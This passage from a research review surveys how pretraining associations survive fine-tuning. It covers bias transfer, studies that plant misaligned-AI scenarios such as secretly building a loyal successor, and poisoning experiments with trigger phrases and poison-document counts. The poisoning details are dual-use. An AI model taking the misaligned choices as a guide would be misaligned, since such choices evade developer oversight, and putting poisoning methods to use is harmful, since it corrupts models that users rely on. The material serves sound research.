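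The inserted names belonged to real people, so BART's errors might have come from memorized facts about those people, such as Tsukahara. To check, the researchers inserted names from outside Wikipedia. The error rate was 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese names, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French. Memorized facts about famous people therefore can't explain the high rate for Asian names.

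The fine-tuning method changed the number of errors, but Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the distribution across nationalities stayed essentially the same. The regional figures partly support this conclusion, since Asian names always produced the most errors and European names the second most. But training only the last layer cut European errors by 77% and Asian errors by 57%, so the imbalance between the two grew.

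Training fewer weights led to fewer errors, even though it preserves more of the pretrained model. This is probably because a nationality error requires both a tendency to add facts that the article lacks and an association that supplies the fact. The summaries used for fine-tuning came from XSum, a noisy dataset known to make models invent things, and training all the weights may instil that tendency more thoroughly. When the researchers fine-tuned BART on two other news datasets, errors became rarer, but the rank correlation with BART's original guesses was even higher, at 0.91 and 0.94. It therefore seems that pretraining largely determined which nationality the model invented, while fine-tuning determined how often it invented one.

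Copying explains some of the improvement from training only the last layer, since that model copied longer stretches and wrote worse summaries. It doesn't explain the result for adapters, which halved the errors while copying slightly less than the fully trained model.

### Swapping the instruction data

BART's errors might still come partly from the fine-tuning data, if those data contain the same links between names and countries. Itzhak and colleagues used cross-tuning to separate the influence of pretraining from that of the fine-tuning data. They trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which changed the order of the examples and the starting values of the newly added weights, for a total of twelve fine-tuned models.

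They then tested each model for 32 cognitive biases. Most of these are habits of judgement, but many depend on a cue that should not affect the answer. To test anchoring, for instance, they asked the model what share of a budget to allocate, with one prompt first asking whether the share should be more than 74% and the other leaving that question out. The bias score is the normalised difference between the model's average answers to the two prompts. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model is biased in the same direction as people typically are.

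The 32 scores form a vector for each model, and the question is which vectors lie close together. If the instruction data determine the biases, then OLMo and T5 should resemble each other after training on Flan. If pretraining does, then the OLMo models should resemble each other whichever dataset they were trained on. One measure of this is the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. The score is

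(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all models. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By an algorithm that sees no labels | 0.104 | 0.052 |

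Grouping by pretrained model gave clearly better clustering scores than grouping by instruction dataset. With one measurement per bias, it matched the grouping found by k-means, an algorithm that groups the vectors without using the model labels. With the finer measurements, it did better than k-means. Shuffling the labels showed that groups this distinct would rarely arise by chance.

Still, 0.104 is a low score. Models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with about 4% for models that shared instruction data. With the finer scores, the grouping by instruction dataset was also statistically significant. Pretraining had a stronger influence on the overall pattern than instruction data, but both influences were modest. This is a weaker result than the paper's statement that instruction tuning makes "only minor adjustments".

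Random variation also mattered. Scores averaged over three seeds correlated only moderately with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The developers used full fine-tuning, whereas Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA and a reduced version of Flan, so seeds are not the only source of the difference.

On a test of whether the believability of a conclusion sways judgements of valid arguments, pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and pretrained T5 scored −0.03, both close to zero. After the developers' fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, the scores of most OLMo models stayed negative and those of most T5 models stayed positive. Whatever the models inherited was barely visible in their behaviour until fine-tuning brought it out, so an auditor who tested only the base models would have found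 almost no sign of it.

OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining, so the first comparison can't separate these effects. The researchers repeated the analysis on versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are more alike, and these also grouped by pretrained model. LoRA can't explain this second result because these versions were fully fine-tuned.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) also held the fine-tuning data constant in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a study of reward models, which score responses during preference optimisation. They gave each model a prompt asking for "the greatest thing ever" in one word and recorded its score for every possible single-token answer. Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement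 and freedom.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical preference data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early but levelled off a third of the way through training and never closed. Closing most of it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000, so that threshold isn't general. A preference for "love" over "freedom" is a matter of values rather than fact, so the study bears more on how long pretrained tendencies last than on false beliefs. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, likewise found that the choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the feedback dataset or alignment method.

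### Size and pattern

Several of these studies found that a bias shrank while its pattern stayed much the same. The size of a bias is how strongly the cue affects the answers on average, and its pattern is which cases it affects most and in which direction. The invented figures below show how many percentage points more often a model picks each occupation when a sentence contains "he" than when it contains "she".

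| Occupation | Before | After: halved | After: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | +60 | +30 | −60 |
| Mechanic | +40 | +20 | −40 |
| Cook | +10 | +5 | −10 |
| Secretary | −40 | −20 | +40 |
| Nurse | −50 | −25 | +50 |
| Average size, ignoring signs | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Correlation with "before" | | 1 | −1 |

Halving every bias figure halves the average but leaves the correlation between old and new figures at 1. The correlation is 1 whenever each new figure equals k times the old one plus a constant, for any positive k, even 0.01. A developer therefore can't judge from a high correlation whether the bias has become harmless, or from a fall in the average whether the same people still bear most of the errors.

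Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after adaptation in *Bias after Prompting*. They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, and tested which occupation a model linked to the pronoun. In some sentences the grammar or meaning determines which occupation the pronoun refers to, as in "The carpenter called the nurse and asked her for advice." In others, such as "The carpenter called the nurse because she was late", the pronoun could refer to either.

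One study first tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral by comparing the probabilities of two possible continuations, then tested the same models with multiple-choice prompts. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the biases measured in the two tests was at least 0.94 for every model, but for Llama 3 70B the average size of the bias fell from 22.0 points in the first test to 9.9 in the second. Correlations were lower for some other kinds of bias, falling to 0.42 in a separate question-answering test for nationality, the kind closest to the surname example.

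Prompting does not change a model's weights, so a second comparison, between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, is better evidence about fine-tuning. Mistral's average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points, with a correlation of 0.99 between the patterns of bias across occupations before and after tuning. Falcon's fell from 30.9 to 29.5, with a correlation of 0.98. Instruction tuning made the bias somewhat smaller and hardly changed which occupations it affected.

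Falcon's small change combines a fall in bias from 23.9 to 19.2 points on sentences with a definite answer and a rise from 38.0 to 39.7 on ambiguous ones. Prompting had a similar effect on Llama 3 8B, whose bias fell much further on unambiguous sentences, from 27.7 to 7.3 points, and rose from 46.0 to 48.7 on ambiguous ones. The models came to use the sentence more when it contained the answer, but still relied on the stereotype when it didn't. In the two-weight model, this is as if adaptation raised the weight on the document and did not change the weight on the surname. A test with only unambiguous sentences would make the stereotype appear nearly gone.

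Instructing a model to be fair had little effect on its bias in an earlier version of *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024). An instruction to promote gender equality lowered Llama 3 8B's average bias from 27.8 to 25.8 points, while an instruction to embrace misogyny raised it to 32.8. The correlation with the original pattern stayed at 0.92 or above for every model tested.

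Stronger prompting can change the pattern. Sivakumar and colleagues began each prompt with statements that reversed the stereotypes, such as a claim that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The correlation went from 0.98 to −0.62 for Llama 3 8B but remained at 0.87 for Falcon. Reversing the stereotypes replaces one unreliable cue with another, and Llama's average bias was still 18 points.

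### From correlation to cause

Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, and a correlation of 0.99 would not support one by itself. When they questioned the same model in two ways, the weights were identical, so the correlation mainly shows that the two tests agree. The weights do differ between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, but the instruction data may contain the same stereotypes as the pretraining corpus, because people wrote much of both and more people have written about female nurses than male ones.

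The RoBERTa model without pretraining had no biases to inherit from pretraining, yet its biases across occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the pretrained model. Anyone who saw only that figure might have wrongly concluded that the biases came from pretraining.

To show that an association in the pretrained model causes behaviour after fine-tuning, researchers have to change the association, keep the fine-tuning the same and see whether the final behaviour changes. Steed and colleagues did this with their embedding correction and found almost no effect. Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) changed the association in newer models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3) in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* and found that it did affect the final behaviour.

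Their method uses questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with the possible answers "women" and "men". Training lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer, raises the probability of the other answer and penalises the squared difference between the two probabilities. A further penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on neutral prompts. The researchers then used the altered models to make predictions from three standard datasets about credit, employment and income, either by feeding the models' internal representations to a separate classifier or by fine-tuning the models themselves. In most settings, the predictions treated men and women more equally than those of the unaltered models, with no significant loss of accuracy.

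This result is better evidence of transfer than any of the correlations, and there are plausible reasons why it differs from the RoBERTa result. The correction to RoBERTa changed only its word embeddings, so links in deeper layers may have survived. Arzaghi and colleagues trained the model's answers directly, using questions about money and work, which are close to the final tasks. Their result may not hold when the correction targets one subject and the task is about another.

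### Metrics and model types

Steed and colleagues measured bias using pronoun probabilities before fine-tuning and a classifier's success rates afterwards. A low correlation between the two might mean that the bias changed, or only that the tests measure different things. Sivakumar and colleagues avoided this problem by using one measure throughout, which probably partly explains why their correlations are much higher.

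Even a single measure can rank models differently on different data. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) studied 29 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The version with the fourth-lowest gender bias on a whole set of photographs had the highest bias on photographs with guitars. Across all the versions, the rank correlation between overall gender bias and bias on guitar photographs was −0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero.

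Ramos and colleagues also trained systems built on these models to answer questions about images and write captions. They checked 28 combinations of bias measure, task and personal attribute, and found no consistent link between bias before and after this training. They traced this partly to the training method, in which each version of CLIP had to adapt to a language model whose weights stayed fixed. This made the versions more alike, and their original differences in bias stopped mattering.

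These correlations are calculated across models, so they measure whether more biased versions of CLIP lead to more biased captioning systems. Ladhak et al. and Sivakumar et al. calculated theirs within a single model, across countries or occupations. Both kinds of result can hold at once, because every model could link "nurse" with women and "carpenter" with men before and after fine-tuning, while the ranking of the models by total bias is reshuffled at random.

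The type of output probably also matters. To turn RoBERTa into a classifier, developers add a new output layer, which has to learn from the fine-tuning data what counts as a surgeon or a toxic comment. A model that writes text usually keeps its output layer from pretraining, so an existing link between a Japanese name and the word "Japan" can affect its answer directly. This would help explain why the evidence against transfer comes mostly from classifiers, while BART generated made-up birthplaces. However, no study here varied only the type of output, and Arzaghi and colleagues did find transfer in classifiers.

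## Experiments that plant an association in pretraining

A planted association is one that experimenters deliberately add to the pretraining data. They know its source and how much text contains it (the dose), they can keep it out of the fine-tuning data, and they can compare the result with a control model trained without it. BART's link between Japanese names and Tokyo, by contrast, came from text that nobody controlled, so researchers could only estimate its strength and could not rule out that the fine-tuning data had added to it.

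Adding documents also adds training, so the control model has to match in everything except the content of those documents. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 13.6 million tokens of documents about animal welfare, mixed with an equal amount of educational web text. The control model got twice as much of the web text instead, so both models trained on the same number of tokens.

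### Text about well and badly behaved AI

Web text contains many stories and articles in which an AI deceives people or resists shutdown. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on text about such behaviour makes a model more likely to choose it when a prompt says that the model is an AI. The behaviour of fictional computers is not a good reason to expect the same of a particular assistant, so the link is a spurious association. Unlike a prediction about Petkov's birthplace, a prediction that an AI assistant will behave badly may make itself true, because the model making the prediction is the assistant.

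The experiment compared four main models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary, unfiltered text. For the second, a keyword filter removed documents about AI, roughly 9% of the corpus, and repeats of the remaining text filled the gap. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text with about 1% synthetic documents added, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. One model got "negative" documents, in which the AI takes the harmful option, and the other got "positive" documents, in which it takes the acceptable one.

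The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers would want, such as secretly building a successor loyal to the AI. The misalignment rate is how often a model picked that action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt that varied the layout and the order of the options. Random guessing would give a rate of 50%. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would generalise to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

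All the models then went through identical post-training, which consisted of two passes through 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on roughly 260,000 pairs of responses. The researchers also trained variants in which the synthetic documents were added only late, either in midtraining (the last 9% or so of base-model training, which uses higher-quality text) or in a short extra stage after that. The table gives misalignment rates on the questions that had matching documents. The last column gives the rates when the prompt included an instruction to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

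| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After, no such prompt | After, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Negative text added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Negative text in midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Negative text after midtraining | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Positive text added throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
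| Positive text in midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Positive text after midtraining | 1% | 15% | 9% |

The positive text had a large effect that persisted after post-training, when the rate was 9%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. On the held-back questions, the final rates were 7% and 31%. The negative text, which was added throughout, raised the rate before post-training by only six points and did not raise it on the held-back questions.

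How much of the planted effect survived post-training depends on which models are compared. The gap between the unfiltered and positive models shrank from 36 points to 24, so about two thirds of it remained. But the unfiltered model is an imperfect control, because it trained on slightly less text and its answers were the most biased by position, which pulls a model's rate towards 50%. The positive and negative models are better matched, since both trained on the same amount of synthetic text. The gap between them fell from 42 points to 12, so a little over a quarter remained. For the late variants, nearly half of the gap remained. These fractions are rough because the prompts before and after post-training differed.

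Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The misalignment rates stayed near their post-training levels, whereas elasticity would predict a drift back towards the base models' rates.

### More negative text, better final behaviour

Surprisingly, after post-training, the model with extra negative text chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, less often than the unfiltered model, which had seen far fewer such examples. The same happened on the held-back questions (15% against 31%). If bad examples in pretraining simply added to bad behaviour in the finished model, the model that had seen more of them would have behaved worse.

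Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The idea comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), in which Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. An automated rater scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100. On one set of prompts, the base model scored 41.4 with no 4chan text and 49.5 with 10%. After DPO, the model trained with 10% was the less toxic of the two, scoring 27.5 against 38.9. With 20%, the score after DPO was slightly higher, at 29.3.

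Li and colleagues argue that a model with few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so training cannot suppress it cleanly. Some of their evidence supports this. Probes detected toxic text more accurately in a model trained with 4chan posts, though only by about one percentage point on average. The benefit of adding 4chan text also depended on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the scores differed little (39.3 without 4chan text and 37.6 with 10%). DPO gained more, possibly because it trains on rejected responses and so can use a clearer representation of what to avoid.

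The late variants complicate this explanation. The model with negative text throughout was trained on the same negative documents in midtraining as the midtraining-only model, and on about ten times as many before that. Yet its rate before post-training was 51%, compared with 67% for the midtraining-only model. The extra negative documents were therefore associated with better behaviour even before post-training, so a mechanism that works through post-training cannot fully explain the results. Tice and colleagues noticed that the rate for the model with negative text throughout fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of negative documents had not changed. They found no obvious fault in the set-up and have no explanation. Each condition had only one training run, so chance may have played a part.

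The content of the negative documents may matter too. They explained why the AI had rejected the other option, so a model trained on billions of tokens of them also learned a good deal about acceptable behaviour. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test with documents that leave out the rejected option.

Late negative text did leave a lasting increase. The two late variants ended at 42% and 43%, about nine points above the unfiltered model, even though they were trained on about a tenth as much negative text as the model that ended at 21%. For an inherited association, the timing of the text may predict more about the finished model than the amount.

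Timing also mattered in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Three models saw only safe text until 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through training, when harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger and examples of refusals were added. A fourth saw only safe text throughout. With ordinary sampling, the fourth was the least safe base model, and the 20% and 60% models were the safest. Those two also did best after instruction tuning. Starting earlier also meant adding more of this text, so the design does not fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

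### Planted behaviours that survive a chatbot's training

Security researchers had already tried planting behaviours in pretraining, because anyone can publish text on the web and some of it ends up in training data. They call this tampering poisoning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to follow poisoning through to a finished chatbot. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, they pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had altered, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

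Three of the four planted behaviours survived post-training. The first was producing gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, which some of the finished models did for almost every prompt containing the phrase. The second was repeating the prompt when a trigger was present, which could reveal private instructions. The third, which needed no trigger, was favouring one product over another or getting a factual comparison wrong. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model said after post-training that Texas was slightly smaller than California. The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests when a trigger was present, did not measurably survive.

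The gradient argument explains much of this pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning data doesn't contain the invented trigger phrase, so little in that data would weaken the phrase's link to gibberish. But safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, and these pairs are close to counterexamples for the fourth behaviour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may also have been too weak to learn that behaviour. The trigger still changed the replies to harmful requests, often into incoherent text.

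The false comparisons are the closest of the four to a surname association, because they affect anyone who asks about the subject. But they are falsehoods about particular things. The surname error comes from true statements about other people, and Zhang and colleagues planted nothing of that kind.

### Dose, model size and length of post-training

Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish behaviour persisted when they cut the altered share of tokens to 0.001%. A later study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), suggests that success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. The researchers planted a similar behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. One hundred documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models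 trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

For memorised text, the share of the training data does matter. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining up to 256 times each. At the same number of repeats, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised them less well than one trained on 100 billion. One plausible reason that invented triggers behave differently is that ordinary text contains nothing like them, so more of it does little to disturb what the model has learned. A biography resembles millions of other documents, which can overwrite what the model learned from it. Surnames are more like biographies, because a corpus mentions "-kov" names in many other contexts.

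The biographies also show that timing matters. When Wei and colleagues inserted text only in the first quarter of pretraining, the final model had not memorised it. Text inserted only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than the same text spread evenly. Souly and colleagues likewise found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a planted tendency to switch from English to German. Neither team tested whether the effect of its planted text survives post-training.

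Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of how model size affects whether a planted association survives fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, they planted preferences between rival companies, such as Citroën over Renault, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on safety and chat data that contained none of the planted text. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model preferred the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did.

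| Parameters | 0.001% dose, before fine-tuning | 0.001% dose, after | 0.1% dose, before fine-tuning | 0.1% dose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the higher dose, the effect before fine-tuning hardly changed with model size, but the share that survived fine-tuning dropped from about 40% in the smallest model to under 15% in the two largest. At the lower dose, larger models picked up the preference more readily and then lost most of it during fine-tuning. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundredfold difference in dose had almost no effect on the preference that remained after fine-tuning. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the final effects are very small and there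 were only 20 test comparisons for each of three pairs of companies.

Part of the drop may also come from a change in test format. Graf and colleagues questioned each base model in the same format as its planted text, but questioned the fine-tuned models in a chat format. A preference could remain in the weights and still show up less often in the new format. This matters most for the planted text without dialogue labels, which looked most like ordinary prose. That text produced an 18-point preference in the 1.3-billion-parameter base model and none after fine-tuning.

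Large models do not forget everything, despite the trend in the table. Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models kept a substantial effect, although their dose was ten times Graf and colleagues' highest and their planted text concerned AI assistants, the role that post-training teaches. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of size for most of the behaviours they studied, but larger models were more prone to repeat their prompts. Size, dose and subject all vary between these studies, so their results do not form a single trend.

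There is even less evidence on longer post-training. Tice and colleagues trained on an extra 728 million tokens with little effect, but that training was unrelated to AI behaviour. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether midtraining effects survive post-training. It cites another 2026 study in which such effects tended to disappear when models were trained to reason step by step. None of the other experiments described here included that kind of training, which is now standard for the most capable models.

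### Planted and natural associations

Planted text usually contains fewer exceptions and less irrelevant material than the text that creates natural associations. Tice and colleagues produced about 2,800 negative and 2,800 positive documents for each scenario, and the AI made the same kind of choice in every document in a set. In the invented corpus from the first section, by contrast, one in ten people with a "-kov" surname was born outside Russia, and most real sentences about such people don't mention birthplace.

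Tice and colleagues also tried adding 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. This reduced misalignment far less than their usual documents did, even though they usually added only about 500 million tokens in midtraining. One reason seems to be that much of a novel concerns scenery and plot, so less of the text is about the AI. The usual documents also described situations close to those in the test, which may explain more of the difference.

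Uniform text could also make a planted association weaker than a natural one. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. When each biography was repeated many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at recalling personal details from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies. A surname association appears in thousands of differently worded articles, so it may be easier to trigger in a new context than a planted preference that appears in a few dozen similar passages. It is therefore unclear whether planting experiments overstate or understate how long natural associations last.

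Keeping the planted association out of the fine-tuning data makes clear that the model learned it in pretraining, but real instruction data often contain the cue too. None of these studies planted an association in pretraining and then varied how often the fine-tuning data matched it, which would be needed to study how such data change an inherited association.

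## Experiments that follow a planted association into later behaviour

In the pretraining experiments, researchers mostly questioned their models directly about the planted subject, for example by asking them to choose between Citroën and Renault. A model might link "-kov" to Russia only when somebody asks for a birthplace. The link would do more harm if the model also reasoned from it, for instance by telling Ivan Petkov, a Bulgarian citizen, to apply for a visa he doesn't need for a trip to Berlin. The invented nationalities in BART's summaries were an indirect effect of this kind.

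Researchers who study indirect effects usually plant the association with less compute, by training a finished chat model further on documents with the next-token loss used in pretraining. This imitates pretraining, except that the model learns the association after post-training instead of before it. In several of the pretraining experiments, late text left stronger traces than early text, so this method may overstate how much an association from ordinary pretraining affects a model.

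### Two traits of an invented character

Fine-tuning a model on one behaviour sometimes brings out another that the training examples never showed. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned on prompts unrelated to code. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) call such a relationship a behavioural coupling and test whether documents can create one.

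The researchers invented three characters with two traits each. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics and quantum computing to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. For each character, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 1,000 documents, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. The researchers mixed these with an equal amount of educational web text, for a total of about 900,000 words per character. They then trained all the weights of Qwen3.5-9B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B on the mixture.

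In a second stage, they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's traits. For Acaciawl, the questions were about the model's favourite animal and the answers named the owl. The researchers then asked ten questions about the trait left out of this training, such as what the model's favourite tree was, and sampled ten answers to each. Another Gemini model judged whether each answer showed the trait.

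None of the answers showed the untrained trait after training on the documents alone. After both stages, between 23% and 93% did, depending on the character and the model. The range for Qwen3.5-9B was 49% to 93%. One model, fine-tuned in the second stage only to express an interest in quantum research, began to say that its goal was to subjugate humanity. The second stage had no such effect on models that had not been trained on the documents. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 regraded the same answers, the rates were 25% to 93%.

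A shared weight, as in the surname example, can produce this result. Suppose the model's output is v·a for owls and v·b for acacias, where a and b hold what the model has learned about Acaciawl and v is how far the model answers as Acaciawl would. The documents set a and b to 1 but leave v at 0, because they describe a character without making the model play it, so both outputs are 0. Fine-tuning on owls then pushes v·a towards 1. With squared loss and small steps, v ends at about 0.79. The acacia output therefore also rises to about 0.79, although no fine-tuning example mentioned a tree and b never changed. Without the documents, b is 0 and the acacia output stays at 0 whatever v is.

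Hahm and colleagues start from a similar hypothesis, that fine-tuning on a behaviour can select a character associated with it, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

### Selectivity and composition

Hahm and colleagues tested whether any further fine-tuning would bring out the untrained trait, since the result would then be weak evidence of a link between the two traits. They took the Qwen models that had been trained on the documents and fine-tuned them on similar behaviours, such as a preference for cats or eagles. The models learned these behaviours perfectly but rarely showed the untrained trait. The table gives the share of answers that showed this trait, along with results from other conditions.

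| Treatment of Qwen3.5-9B | Prefers acacias | Wants to conquer humanity | Discourages friendships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on owls, quantum research or duck style, without documents | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning on a similar behaviour | 0% (cats), 9% (eagles) | 0% (AI), 10% (chemistry) | 0% (classroom teacher), 4% (Mickey Mouse) |
| Documents, then only a prompt asking for owls, quantum research or duck style | 56% | 47% | 45% |
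| Documents, then unlearning, then fine-tuning on owls, quantum research or duck style | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of this selectivity may come from the wording of the documents. Gemini's instructions for Acaciawl included a rule that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. A model fine-tuned to like cats had therefore already been trained on text in which cat lovers choose other trees. Quanquer's instructions described quantum research as the alien's only route to conquest. Ducky's instructions contained no such exclusion, so its rates of 0% and 4% are the best evidence that couplings are selective. A developer could fine-tune a model with a selective coupling for many purposes without seeing the unwanted trait, which is one argument for auditing a model by fine-tuning it in several ways.

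Couplings can also form between traits that no document describes together. Hahm and colleagues added 1,000 more documents for each character, linking the trait left out of fine-tuning to a new one. For Acaciawl, these documents did not mention owls and said that the favourite city of those who love acacias is Gumi, in South Korea. After fine-tuning on owls alone, the model named Gumi in 100% of its answers. In 71% of answers, the version of Quanquer fine-tuned on quantum research said it wanted a Dyson sphere (a structure that encloses a star) around Polaris. The version of Ducky fine-tuned to talk like a duck recommended whisky as a birthday present for classmates in 64%. An AI judge checked the 8,098 documents and found none that described owls together with Gumi, or the corresponding pair for either of the other characters.

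The surname link could combine with others in the same way. If some texts connect "-kov" surnames with Russia and others connect Russia with chess, a model might assume that Petkov plays chess. However, Hahm and colleagues' documents stated their links much more plainly than most text does. Gemini's instructions for Acaciawl called a love of acacias a "marker" of a love of Gumi, and those for Ducky stated that the whisky was meant to cause trouble between the user and a classmate. The experiment therefore shows that a model can combine links across documents, but not how often ordinary text leads it to do so.

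Couplings don't always work in both directions. Fine-tuning on acacias brought out the preference for owls in 100% of answers, and fine-tuning on conquest brought out the interest in quantum research in 97%. But a model fine-tuned to discourage friendships never explained science like a duck. Its training answers were in plain English, which may have taught it to avoid the duck style.

### Prompting, steering and unlearning

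A planted association can affect behaviour even without the second stage of training. When Hahm and colleagues used prompts to instruct the models to show one trait, the other appeared in about half of the answers on average, and in 21% to 73% depending on the prompt. The same prompts had no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. A developer who asks a model with this association to play a cheerful rubber duck could therefore find that it also advises users to drop their friends.

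The researchers got similar results from steering, which changes a model's activations while it is writing an answer. To make a steering vector for owls, they took the average activations for answers that preferred owls and subtracted the average for contrasting answers, such as ones that preferred eagles. Adding this vector at one layer made the model prefer owls, and in some settings acacias too. With the best settings, the untrained trait appeared in 60% of answers for Acaciawl, 90% for Quanquer and 70% for Ducky. These maxima overstate how well the method works, because the researchers tried every layer at several strengths and sampled only ten answers each time. But none of the settings brought out the trait in a model trained without the documents.

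The owl vector might have worked simply because it overlapped with the acacia vector. To test this, the researchers removed the overlap. If p is the owl vector and q the acacia vector, the corrected vector is

p − (p·q / |q|²) q

which is at right angles to q. Steering with the corrected vectors still produced the untrained trait in up to 60% to 80% of answers. Linear overlap therefore can't fully explain the effect, although the two traits could still be connected in later layers.

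Unlearning prevented the unwanted trait from appearing in any answer. After training the model on the documents, the researchers lowered the probability it gave to 1,000 examples of the unwanted trait, relative to a frozen copy of the model. They then fine-tuned it on the wanted trait, which appeared in 98% to 100% of answers. The method works only if the developer already knows which trait to remove. The unlearning examples also used the same kinds of question as the test, so the training may have suppressed the answers without removing the link. If so, the suppression is a wrapper like those that Jain and colleagues found in models that counted letters.

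The exact percentages in all these experiments should be read with caution, because each trait had only ten questions and the reported error bars cover variation between sampled answers, not between sets of documents or training runs. The second stage was also much narrower than ordinary post-training, which covers thousands of subjects and would rarely push a model so hard towards one invented character.

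### Using a claim and defending it

A planted false fact can cause errors in a model's calculations or plans, whereas a planted favourite tree affects few other answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) devised tests of "belief depth", which is how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. "Belief" here refers to a model's answers and activations, and the tests don't depend on whether a model can believe anything in the human sense.

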